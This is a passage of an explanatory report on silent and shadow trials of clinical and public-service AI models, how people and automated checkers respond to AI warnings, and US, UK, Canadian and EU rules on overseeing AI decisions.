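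An AUC of 0.85 on these scans isn't strong evidence that the model was fixed, because the researchers had tested one fix after another on the same scans until something worked. So they retrained the model on the old and new images together and ran a second silent trial with 711 scans from 202 children. The AUC in that trial was 0.91, which is much better evidence.

The AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, but a clinic has to choose one. At the researchers' cut-off, the final model flagged 97% of the blocked kidneys in the second trial and 46% of the unblocked ones, so only about one flag in five was correct. The false-alarm rate had been 31% on the original stored images, so by this measure the model never fully recovered. It might still help, since it would have cleared about 340 of the 636 unblocked scans while missing about 2 of the 75 blocked ones.

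These figures are less precise than they look because many children had several scans and the researchers treated each scan as independent. The results for small groups are even less precise. The model found all six blocked kidneys among girls in the second trial, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity for girls could be as low as about 60%. The researchers counted a kidney as blocked if the child eventually had surgery, so the model learned to predict surgeons' decisions, including any unnecessary operations.

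A test on a few dozen recent images would probably have revealed the format problem too, with much less effort. The silent trial was useful because it made the team compare old and new images before any surgeon relied on the model. It also gave them time to survey families. Of the 44 who responded, 68% supported the use of AI in their care, and some of the others feared that it would replace contact with the doctor.

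### Smaller losses at Stanford and Great Ormond Street

Most models fail less completely than the one in Toronto. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) ran 12 models silently at Stanford Health Care from 11 January to 15 February 2023. Each model predicts whether a particular laboratory result, such as a patient's sodium level, will be abnormal. The aim is to discourage tests whose results doctors could have predicted.

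A model made its prediction whenever a clinician signed an order for the relevant test. Since the clinician didn't see the prediction, the laboratory did the test as usual and supplied the true answer. Few silent trials get such complete labels so quickly. The blood-count models alone covered nearly 19,000 patients.

All 12 models had a lower AUC in the silent trial than on stored records from 2015 to 2021. The fall ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium and averaged about 0.05. The sodium model fell from 0.79 to 0.71, so it ranked a normal result above an abnormal one 29% of the time instead of 21%. Chance could explain some of the smaller falls but is unlikely to explain all 12.

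Corbin and colleagues suggest three causes. Patients and practice may have changed since 2021. Some information in the research database may not have been available at the time of the order. The software that translates between the research and live record formats may also have made mistakes. The researchers didn't measure how much each cause contributed, but they found that the models did better for patients with more recorded data. They recommend basing the final decision to deploy on the silent results. Cloud computing for the whole trial cost less than $300, not counting the engineers and data scientists who connected the models to the hospital's records.

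*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts whether a heart patient at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, will stay for up to three days or for longer. The model was right 88% of the time on 302 stored cases and 77.6% of the time in a silent run on 1,052 admissions from January to June 2024.

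The paper describes the silent results as "consistent with the test set evaluations", but the error rate had nearly doubled, from 12% to 22.4%. At about 175 admissions a month, that means 39 wrong predictions a month instead of 21. With this many patients, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. A different mix of short and long stays can't explain most of it either, because the model did worse on both. It recognised 70% of short stays, down from 79%, and 82% of long ones, down from 91%.

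The abstract also says that the model outperformed clinicians. That comparison used 50 stored cases and six clinicians, and the published figure is for a different model, the language model BioClinical-BERT. The comparison doesn't show that the model in the silent run would have beaten the hospital's staff on the same admissions.

A team that hopes to use a model can easily describe a ten-point fall as consistent, while a sceptic can call it a failure. Both hospitals would have had a firmer basis for a decision if they had written down beforehand how large a fall they would accept.

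### Choosing what should raise an alarm

A hospital can also use a shadow run to set up a product it has already chosen. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) studied software in Greater Manchester that looks for 124 findings on chest X-rays. Each site has to decide which findings should move an X-ray up the queue for a radiologist to read. Some X-rays that show cancer will wait in the ordinary queue if the site chooses too few findings, but the fast queue will become just as slow if it chooses too many.

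The software ran in shadow mode at seven hospital trusts during June and July 2024 and processed 13,802 X-rays requested by general practitioners. The researchers also ran it on older X-rays from 1,282 patients known to have lung cancer, then compared three sets of findings.

| Findings that raise priority | Known cancers moved up the queue | All X-rays moved up the queue | Flag precision (estimated) |
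|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% | 8.4% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% | 4.4% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% | 2.6% |

The researchers chose the middle row. Compared with the first row, it would give priority to about 7 more of the cancers among the 13,802 X-rays, and to about 1,490 more X-rays without cancer, which is about 210 for each extra cancer. Moving from the middle row to the third would add well over 1,000 X-rays without cancer for each extra cancer. The choice seems reasonable. Without the shadow run, the trusts could only have guessed how many X-rays each option would give priority to.

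Workload is the only column in the table that the shadow run measured directly. Nobody determined which of the 13,802 patients had cancer, so the researchers assumed that 1% did, based on earlier studies. This assumption hardly affects the estimated specificity, but it does affect flag precision, which would fall from 4.4% to about 2.2% if the true share were 0.5%, and rise to about 8.9% if it were 2%.

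The 95.9% comes from the older X-rays, and it is high partly because the researchers included only cancers for which a radiologist had already reported something abnormal. According to a safety body that Bramley and colleagues cite, up to 20% of lung cancers can't be detected on a chest X-ray. If the software missed that full 20%, it would give priority to about 77% of all lung cancers. The selection also makes it impossible to tell whether the software finds cancers that radiologists overlook, which would be its most valuable use as a checker.

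Bramley and colleagues also report that 99.95% of the X-rays without a priority flag would be free of cancer. They assume that 99% of all the X-rays are cancer-free, so randomly assigned flags would achieve 99%. A more informative comparison is that about one in 1,900 unflagged X-rays would show a cancer, against one in 100 overall. The researchers included employees of the vendor, Annalise.ai, and of the company that runs the software platform, so an independent replication would be useful.

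### What 75 silent trials measured, and who publishes them

These studies measured rather different things, which is typical of the field. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026), led from Adelaide University, screened 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. The articles differed widely in how they defined a silent trial, why the trial was run and what they reported. Nearly all gave technical measures such as the AUC and flag precision. Far fewer reported checking the model's outputs against what clinicians had established about the patients in that setting, and those checks varied a lot in thoroughness. Researchers also paid less attention to how people would work with the tool or what staff and patients wanted from it.

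Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, said in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials focused on measures with no clinical use, while others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials, but the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI) is writing some to help hospitals prepare for and run useful trials. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to be compulsory before a hospital adopts an AI tool.

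*Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) sets out the project's argument that hospitals lack local evidence of how well, how fairly and how safely an AI product works. The results from Toronto and Stanford support this, since evidence from stored records didn't fully carry over even within the hospital that supplied them. But if a rule only required a silent trial, a hospital could comply by reporting one more AUC. To be useful, the rule would also have to specify who determines the true answers and what result would stop the hospital from going ahead.

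McCradden and three other members of the project, Lauren Erdman, Anna Goldenberg and Mandy Rickard, also worked on the Toronto trial. So the best-known example of a silent trial's value comes from people who now campaign for silent trials. Their figures are detailed enough for others to check, but equally detailed reports from hospitals with no stake in the method would be useful.

#### The trials that nobody publishes

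The 75 articles don't show how often a silent trial finds a serious fault, because nobody knows how many trials hospitals have run. A hospital that drops a product after a poor result has little reason to publish it, and the vendor has even less. Trials that find nothing interesting may also go unpublished. A failure that the researchers then repaired, as in Toronto, makes a much more appealing paper than either of these.

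Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found that 70 of 86 published randomised trials (81%) of AI tools that clinicians do use reported a positive result on their main measure. Publication bias could explain that figure, but so could researchers only taking promising tools as far as a randomised trial.

One remedy is to register each silent trial in a public database before it starts, as researchers do for drug trials, so that others can see which results were never published. Registration is rare even for studies with higher stakes. According to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026), researchers could link only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA to a registered prospective trial, and found that just three of the devices had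 been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

### A hidden list of people at risk of homelessness

Public services have published much less. The clearest example comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which gives tenants money to prevent evictions. Rental assistance usually goes to people in the order they apply, so those who don't apply in time may get nothing. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues built a model that uses state and county records to rank people facing eviction by their risk of becoming homeless (*Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, 2024). It did at least 20% better than simpler rankings and identified 28% of the people who ended up homeless after the existing process overlooked them.

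The researchers then ran the model in shadow, partly to check that its good results on past data didn't depend on information that would be unavailable when a real decision is made. The results of such a run can mislead, because some people near the top of the model's list may get rental assistance anyway. If the assistance keeps them in their homes, a simple count would treat them as false flags even though the model was right about their risk.

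A more serious limit is that the model predicts who will become homeless, but the county needs to know whom its money would help. These may be different people. Someone at very high risk may have debts or health problems that a few months' rent can't solve, while a smaller payment might be enough for someone at moderate risk. Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard publication, reports that the county's chief analytics officer, Katy Collins, framed the question as who would benefit most.

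A randomised trial in Santa Clara County, California, suggests that payments can prevent homelessness among people at imminent risk of losing their homes. In the trial, reported in *Do homelessness prevention programs prevent homelessness?* (Phillips and Sullivan, 2023), payments averaging nearly $2,000 reduced homelessness by 3.8 percentage points from a base rate of 4.1%. The effect was larger for people who had been homeless before and for those without children. If past homelessness also raises the Allegheny model's risk score, which seems likely, targeting by risk could work well there. But the trial took place in another county and didn't test the model's list.

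Vajiac and colleagues planned a randomised trial of their own to settle both points. It would compare the model's choices with the existing process and measure whether assistance keeps the chosen people out of homelessness. The trial would need money to hand out, and the county's existing funds for preventing evictions were already running down in 2023. It is unclear whether the trial has taken place. Baumann (2025), a member of the team, describes the project's result in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* as an outreach system that "helps distribute rental assistance more effectively". A shadow run can't support that claim, because nobody received assistance as a result of it.

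Published results from shadow runs in other public services are hard to find. One project in one county is too little evidence to say how well the method works for decisions about benefits, policing or child protection.

### Once clinicians see the output

None of the four hospital studies compares a model's silent results with its results after clinicians began to use it. Such comparisons appear to be very rare. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases for studies of clinical AI after the development stage and included 18, ranging from silent trials to interviews about whether hospitals were ready. It describes direct evidence from live use as limited and mostly from wealthy countries and radiology. The other review included 75 silent trials, so the totals clearly depend heavily on the criteria and search terms, and neither is a reliable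 count of the field.

The missing comparison matters because a silent trial, like any shadow run, doesn't show how people respond. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that silent deployment can't directly establish that a tool reduces pathologists' workload. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* adds that a silent trial can show whether the number of alerts would be impractical. Finding out whether patients do better requires a study in which clinicians see the output. At Great Ormond Street, clinicians tried another part of the system, which retrieves similar past patients. Its technical results had been promising, but in 25 intensive-care cases clinicians rated its usefulness at only 4.2 out of 10 at first and 4.4 two weeks later.

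Measuring accuracy again after launch can be misleading, because doctors act on the model's flags. Corbin and colleagues describe models that look worse for this reason as "victims of their own success". Suppose a model flags 100 patients in a silent trial, and 40 of them become seriously ill. After launch, doctors treat the next 100 flagged patients early and prevent half of the expected cases, so only 20 become seriously ill. The model's measured precision falls from 40% to 20%, although the model hasn't changed and the patients are better off.

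The opposite can happen with the kidney model. If surgeons operate because the model predicts surgery, its predictions will come true more often, whether or not the operations were necessary. With the Stanford models, doctors may cancel the tests whose results are easiest to predict. The hospital would then have no results to compare with those predictions, and the models would seem less accurate because only the harder cases remained.

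A hospital can avoid these distortions by continuing to hide the output for a small random share of patients after launch. Those patients form a permanent silent trial, and comparing their health with other patients' shows whether the tool helps. DEPLOYR has a function for this. *AI as an intervention* treats silent trials as a step before randomised trials, which it describes as especially expensive. In both silent and randomised trials, clinicians won't see some alarms that turn out to be correct.

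### Withholding a correct alarm

Kwong and colleagues argue that researchers have an ethical duty to test AI where it can do the least harm, and that a silent trial protects patients from unproven predictions. If clinicians had seen the output in the team's first trial, they would have received a warning about every scan, including the 387 of unblocked kidneys. Some of those children might have had an unnecessary catheter, dose of radiation or even operation.

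The same argument is weaker in the second trial. The model correctly marked about 73 scans, and some of those children might have had surgery sooner if their doctors had known. It also wrongly marked about 290. Secrecy was still reasonable at the start, when nobody could know that the repaired model would work. By the end, the researchers had good evidence that it could separate the two groups, and withholding its results would have become harder to defend with each further month.

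The justification for a silent trial depends on how uncertain people are about the model, and the trial is meant to reduce that uncertainty. A hospital should therefore decide in advance how long the trial will last and what results would end it early. Otherwise, the trial can continue for months after its question has been answered because nobody has arranged the next step. Stopping too soon is also risky, since a run of correct alarms in the first few weeks may be luck.

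The stakes also differ between tools. Withholding a correct prediction that a child will stay for a week may lead Great Ormond Street to plan its beds badly, whereas withholding a correct warning of a bleed in the brain may lead to a patient's death. The Manchester researchers write that their shadow run posed no risks to patient safety, and patients did receive the same care as they would have without the software. But by the researchers' own estimate, the software would have given priority to about 132 X-rays with a visible cancer, which all stayed in the ordinary queue. Radiologists still read those X-rays, so the likely harm was a delay, but if a radiologist overlooked a cancer, the software's output could have been the only warning.

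The researchers anonymised the data before analysing them, which protects patients' privacy but makes it difficult to later contact someone whose X-ray the software flagged and the radiologist passed as normal. The trusts treated the work as a service evaluation, which didn't require formal ethical approval. The researchers considered patient involvement unnecessary because the software had no direct effect on care, although patients might have had a view on whether they would want to be contacted.

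A compromise is possible where the clinician's decision comes at a definite moment. The software's output could stay hidden until the radiologist has signed the report. A second radiologist from outside the study could then review cases where the software strongly suggests a cancer that the report doesn't mention. The hospital would still get a fair comparison between the software and the first reading, and a patient with an overlooked cancer would have another chance of a diagnosis. This wouldn't have worked as well in Toronto, where the researchers judged the model by whether the child eventually had surgery. A late warning that led to an operation would have changed that outcome.

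A second reading of every flagged X-ray with a normal report would also take a lot of staff time if the software flags a fifth of all X-rays and fewer than one flag in 20 is right. The hospital would have to limit second readings to the strongest warnings and accept that staff would not see some correct ones.

In Allegheny County, the ethical question is different because money for rental assistance is limited. Helping someone on the model's list means that another applicant gets less or nothing. Keeping the list hidden therefore didn't reduce the total amount of help, though it may have sent some of it to people who needed it less. The shortage also makes a randomised trial easier to defend than in a hospital where every patient could have the benefit of a warning. Some people at risk will go without help whatever the county does, and choosing partly by lottery would at least show whether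 the model's list is a better way to choose.

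## Who acts on a warning, and what the rules require

A silent trial ends when people start to see the output. From then on, a checker's usefulness depends on how people or software respond to its warnings. If a bank's checker flags a loan decision, a rule in the bank's software might hold the loan within a second. Alternatively, a loan officer who receives the flag could phone the applicant, find that a payslip belongs to somebody else and correct the decision.

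Warnings about the whole system need to go to a different person. If a challenger model starts to do better than the live one, a loan officer can't do much about it. The bank has to send that warning to someone who can order an investigation, restrict the live model or switch it off.

### More flags than the staff can read

In the earlier example, the checker flagged 4,340 of 100,000 decisions, and 1,400 of the flagged decisions were wrong. If a benefits office makes 100,000 decisions a month and each review takes 10 minutes, reviewing the flagged ones takes about 723 hours a month. That is about six people working 120 hours each.

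If the office has only four reviewers, they read 2,880 flags a month and leave 1,460 unread. After six months, the backlog is 8,760 flags, about three months' work, so the claimant behind a new flag will have received the wrong payment, or none, long before anyone reads it.

The office would do better to raise the threshold until the checker flags only the 2,880 most doubtful decisions. These should contain more errors than the 929 or so expected in a random 2,880 of the original flags, provided the checker's probabilities are at all informative.

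The office also has to decide what happens to a case if nobody responds in time. If the software releases such cases, an overloaded team will let errors through, and if it holds them, claimants will wait. A benefit payment can usually wait a day, but a scan of a suspected stroke can't, so the right default depends on the task.

People may also read each flag less carefully when there are too many. Anthropic's users approved almost every permission request, many probably by reflex, but the approval rate doesn't show how much the number of requests contributed to their inattention. To measure that effect, the benefits office could give some reviewers a short list of flags and others a long one, plant the same known errors in both, and compare how many each group finds.

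### How people use a second opinion

A reviewer who reads a warning may still use it badly. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three randomised experiments on second opinions with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. They all saw the answers of an AI model that was right about 15 of the 20, and some also saw a second opinion.

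The researchers measured over-reliance, the share of the model's wrong answers that participants accepted, and under-reliance, the share of its right answers that they rejected. Over-reliance on a machine is also called automation bias.

The first experiment had 428 participants, and its second opinions came from other workers who had judged the reviews earlier. The researchers selected three sets of these workers, who agreed with the model on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews, and showed each group of participants the opinions of one set. All three groups accepted fewer of the model's wrong answers than participants who saw no second opinion, but they also rejected more of its right ones. Their accuracy didn't change significantly.

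The researchers' regression shows how participants reacted to individual opinions. The table converts the regression results into percentages for a typical participant and review, using the workers who agreed with the model most often.

| What the participant saw | Accepted the model's answer when it was right | Accepted it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer alone | 87% | 79% |
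| A second opinion that agreed with it | 83% | 71% |
| A second opinion that disagreed with it | 67% | 55% |

A disagreement lowered participants' acceptance of the model's answers by 20 percentage points when the model was right and by 24 when it was wrong. Participants became more suspicious of the model but hardly better at telling when it was wrong. When the model was wrong and they had been warned, more than half of their answers still matched the model's.

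The experiment is a poor guide to what a good checker could achieve, partly because many of the second opinions were wrong. In the group that saw the most disagreement, the second opinions differed from the model's on about 14 of 20 reviews, but the model was wrong about only 5. At least 9 of those disagreements were therefore mistaken, so at most about 36% of the warnings were right.

The participants also rushed. Each film review had at least 280 words, so the whole set had at least 5,600, but the median participant finished in 176 seconds. To read everything in that time, they would have had to read about 1,900 words a minute, so at least half of the participants can't have read the reviews properly. The bonus for a correct answer was five cents. The results may apply to an employee who approves hundreds of requests a day, but they are much weaker evidence about a radiologist who signs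 a report.

Lu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 516 new participants and told some of them that the second opinions came from another AI model. The stated source made no significant difference overall. But participants who saw a supposed second AI usually agree with the first, the situation most like using an automated checker, were less accurate than those without second opinions. They rejected more right answers and didn't accept significantly fewer wrong ones.

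In the third experiment, with 336 participants, people saw a second opinion only if they clicked a button to request it. Among everyone who had the button, over-reliance again fell and under-reliance rose. But participants who used the button at least once, and whose second opinions usually agreed with the model, accepted fewer wrong answers than comparable people without the button and didn't reject more right ones. This evidence is encouraging but weaker, because these participants chose to ask for advice and may have been more careful to begin with.

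A hospital therefore can't assume that displaying a checker's answer beside every result will make doctors more accurate. It could display only the strongest warnings and tell doctors how often such warnings have been right. Lu and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but they review research on other remedies. In a meta-analysis, explanations of a model's answer made no significant difference on average. Making people think harder before they accept an answer reduced over-reliance but could increase under-reliance.

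### An owner who can stop the system

Someone also has to be responsible for acting on what the flags reveal about the primary system. In its 2011 guidance to banks, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. It said this takes incentives, competence and influence.

A developer whose bonus depends on a successful launch can investigate a series of flags but has a reason to explain them away. A compliance officer without that conflict may not understand the data, and an outside consultant who does may have no influence. The person responsible for handling warnings should therefore work outside the primary system's team but have access to people who understand the system. The checker's developers also have a conflict of interest, because they will want its flags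 to be right, so neither team should make the final decision about which system made the mistake.

#### What to log, and how soon to respond

The owner needs a log of every disagreement. It should record both systems' answers, who received the flag and when, what that person decided and why, and the true answer if anyone later finds it.

Suppose the benefits office has enough reviewers and they overturn 434 of the 4,340 flagged decisions, or 10%. Since 1,400 of the flagged decisions are wrong, at least 966 errors have survived the review. But the office can discover this only by having experts re-examine a random sample of the flags, including those the reviewers dismissed. Otherwise it can't tell whether a 90% dismissal rate means the flags are useless or the reviewers are dismissing them without reading them.

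The time allowed for a response should depend on how soon the harm becomes hard to undo. The office can correct a small underpayment next month, but an agent's request to delete a database needs an answer before the deletion. If nobody responds within that time, the software should pass the flag to someone more senior, so that the check still works when one person is away.

#### When to suspend

A manager will hesitate to suspend a system that the organisation can't do without. If the benefits office's staff can handle only 5,000 of its 100,000 monthly decisions by hand, a manager with the authority to switch off the system can't use that authority in practice. A practical fallback might be using an older version, applying a set of simple rules, or limiting the system to straightforward cases while people take the rest.

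In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examining banks' use of AI. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights a useful test from the framework: whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that, for more consequential or autonomous systems, a bank may also test in advance how it would detect a failure, suspend the system and carry on without it. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds two preparations: a way to reverse harmful actions, and records detailed enough to reconstruct what an AI system did.

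Stopping a good system by mistake is expensive, so the owner should decide beforehand when to suspend it. Suppose the primary system normally gets 2% of decisions wrong, and a rise in disagreements suggests that this rate has doubled. Experts could label 500 random recent decisions, which should contain about 10 errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one. A rule to suspend the system at 16 or more errors would have about a 5% chance of stopping a system that hasn't changed, and about an 85% chance of stopping one whose error rate has doubled. Where one more error could kill someone, the owner should be able to suspend the system first and label the cases afterwards.

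### Can automated checks replace human review?

Many governments let an algorithm influence important decisions only if a person oversees it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents of this kind, including 23 pieces of proposed or enacted legislation. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment of decision, such as when a judge considers whether to follow an algorithm's assessment that a defendant is safe to release.

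Green argues that most research on how people interact with algorithms suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. He concludes from this that requiring human oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable, so agencies adopt systems they should have rejected. When such a system does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the junior official who approved the decision.

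He wants governments to keep overseeing algorithmic decisions. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency would publish this justification and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

#### The case for automated checks

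Some systems make more decisions than people can check. At 30 seconds each, checking a million of Meta's removals would take more than 8,000 hours, a full day's work for about 1,000 people. An organisation that insists on human review at this volume may get reviews that take a few seconds each, like those the film-review participants gave.

Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is further evidence for the automated check, because the reviewing model stopped far more of them than the testers did. A model can review each case as soon as it arrives, and an organisation can apply the same standard at any hour.

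#### False assurance and divided responsibility

Critics can reply that a second system may give false assurance, as Green says of human oversight. If all five Stanford networks missed a bleed, a doctor who took their agreement as proof would miss it too.

The film-review experiments provide some evidence against this worry. Agreement between the model and the second opinion didn't make participants accept the model's answers more often, and sometimes they accepted them less often. But Green is mainly concerned about institutions. A benefits agency might buy a doubtful system because the vendor promises that another model checks it, and experiments with individual participants can't test that.

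A second system also makes it harder to establish who is responsible. If one company supplies the primary system and another supplies the checker, each can blame the other for a wrongful refusal, and the agency can blame both. A contract can settle who pays, but the claimant still needs one office that must answer the complaint and correct the decision.

Human review also serves a purpose that an automated checker could not, even if it caught every error. As Green explains, officials in courts and welfare agencies have discretion so that they can respond to a person's circumstances. Suppose a claimant missed a deadline because she was in hospital. A second model can confirm that the primary system applied the deadline correctly, but she needs someone with the authority to waive it.

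#### Should automated checkers have to meet Green's standard?

Green's demand for evidence also applies to automated checkers, because his reasoning doesn't depend on the overseer being human. An agency that defends a risky algorithm by pointing to a checker is claiming that the checker works, so it should have to show what share of errors the checker catches in the agency's own cases, counting errors that both systems make, and that final decisions improve once staff receive the flags.

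A checker can meet this standard more easily than a person can in one respect, because the agency can test it on 10,000 old cases in an afternoon. But the agency has to repeat the test after each update to the checker or the system it checks.

Few of the checkers with published results would pass today. Anthropic's command reviewer comes closest because the company compared it directly with people, but the comparison left out false flags. The published results for the Stanford monitor and Meta's second opinion don't show how much either improves final decisions. So none of the three would yet justify using a primary system that would be unacceptable on its own.

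The standard could also be unfair to new systems if nobody applies it to existing practice. Officials who decide cases without an algorithm make mistakes too, and agencies rarely have to prove how accurate those officials are. A fair test would randomly assign cases to officials alone, to the primary system with human review, and to the primary system with an automated checker. The agency could then compare errors, delays and successful appeals across the three groups.

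### US banks: from SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The dispute matters less in banking, where supervisors have long asked for checks on the model as a whole rather than on each decision. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The new guidance, set out in full in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), should be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

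Both texts call for effective challenge. The new one describes the challengers as experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. It also states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. A bank may take this as permission to do without a separate validation department, although the text still warns of conflicts of interest between model developers and validators.

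Validation still has the main parts listed in OCC (2011): conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what actually happened. But benchmarking, or comparison with other models, has moved. A summary of SR 11-7 by the software vendor ModelOp includes it in ongoing monitoring. SR 26-2 mentions it under conceptual soundness, as an option that may be more practical for some models than examining their theory. SR 26-2's passage on monitoring covers whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change, but doesn't mention comparison with a second model.

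The guidance therefore accepts keeping a challenger model in shadow, but a bank could choose another method. SR 26-2 also asks banks to consider the combined risk of several models that rely on the same assumptions, data or methods. This is relevant to any bank that trains its primary and challenger models on the same loan records.

The guidance is not binding, and it states that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The disclaimer's practical effect is uncertain. An opinion piece in American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was in effect a rule, although the agencies had issued it as guidance.

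#### Checkers that fall outside the guidance

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because these technologies are new and changing quickly. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The exclusions apply to checkers as well as primary systems. If a bank has a language model review the decisions of a conventional credit-scoring model, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the reviewer. It also wouldn't cover a few lines of code that check for impossible values. Banks are supposed to use their general risk management to decide what controls such tools need.

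The American Banker piece agrees that the old guidance was a poor fit for language models but objects to removing it without a replacement. It argues that examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge their AI, and that banks won't know what answer would satisfy them.

#### What the agencies have done since

When the agencies issued the guidance, they planned to ask the public "in the near future" for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reported that the request was still only a plan in June. The FDIC did publish a request that mentions agentic AI, but that request concerns examinations of banks' computer systems, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

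Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) carries a Reuters report from October, based on unnamed sources, that all three agencies were meanwhile asking banks how they limit, monitor and approve the actions of AI agents, and how they could shut the agents down. The agencies declined to comment.

The OCC's framework followed on 4 November. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", in line with a recent executive order, and applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Under its main principle, controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology. In an example from OCC (2026), a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents.

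The framework has sixteen components, including human oversight, performance monitoring, testing and independent challenge. Morrison Foerster's summary mentions monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Steptoe notes that a single validation before launch may not be enough for a system whose answers vary or whose vendor keeps changing it.

The framework partly fills the gap, but only as advice to examiners. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC was the first federal bank regulator to release a framework specifically for AI, and the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. It creates no new requirements. A bank could have a second model review an agent's payments and present this as one of its controls, but the framework doesn't require this. The OCC prepared the framework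 with the help of AI, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved it.

### Rules in other countries and in medicine

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has a supervisory statement, SS1/23, for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Since it took effect in May 2024, the PRA has expected these banks to have their models validated independently, monitor the models' performance and make a senior manager responsible for them. A challenger model can help with validation and monitoring, but the PRA doesn't require one.

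Canada's federal government requires experts to review an automated decision system before launch if its decisions could have more than minor effects. Green notes that a person must also make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. A second model that reviews individual decisions would not satisfy either requirement, but the experts could use its results as evidence.

In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the companies that make AI devices more than the hospitals that use them. It lets a manufacturer agree with it in advance on certain future updates and the tests each update must pass. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. A hospital may run a second system to check a cleared product, but the FDA doesn't require it to. NIST's 2026 report on monitoring deployed AI and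 Stanford HAI's policy brief on monitoring clinical AI in real time don't require it either, and neither has legal force.

#### The European Union

European law is the strictest about keeping people involved. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". An organisation can't avoid this restriction by adding a second model, because a decision made by one program and approved by another is still fully automated.

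The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output, stop them and stay aware of automation bias. A checker could help the overseer decide which cases to examine, but the overseer must be a person. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

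Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and robustness, and allows developers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as a backup system. An identical backup protects against a crash but would repeat every wrong decision, so redundancy needn't include a system that checks decisions. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the systems are in use. Providers can do this partly by comparing a system's answers with another's, but the article doesn't require that method.

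Article 60 affects shadow deployment more directly. It lets providers test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market, if they have an approved plan and can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A shadow run meets the last condition because nobody uses its output. But the test can normally last only six months, extendable once by another six, and usually needs the informed consent of the people involved. A lender might find it hard to get consent from every applicant whose file the shadow model processes.

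The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, addressed Green's question in a September 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decisions. The EDPS considers many common assumptions about such oversight too optimistic. The paper is advisory and doesn't change the legal duties.

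| Rule or document | Legal force | Checks by a second system |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, US banks | Guidance, not enforceable | Permits; names comparison with other models as one option |
| OCC framework, US national banks | Advice to examiners | Permits |
| SS1/23, UK banks | Supervisory expectations | Permits; independent validation expected |
| Canada's rules on automated decisions | Binding on federal agencies | Omits; requires review by human experts |
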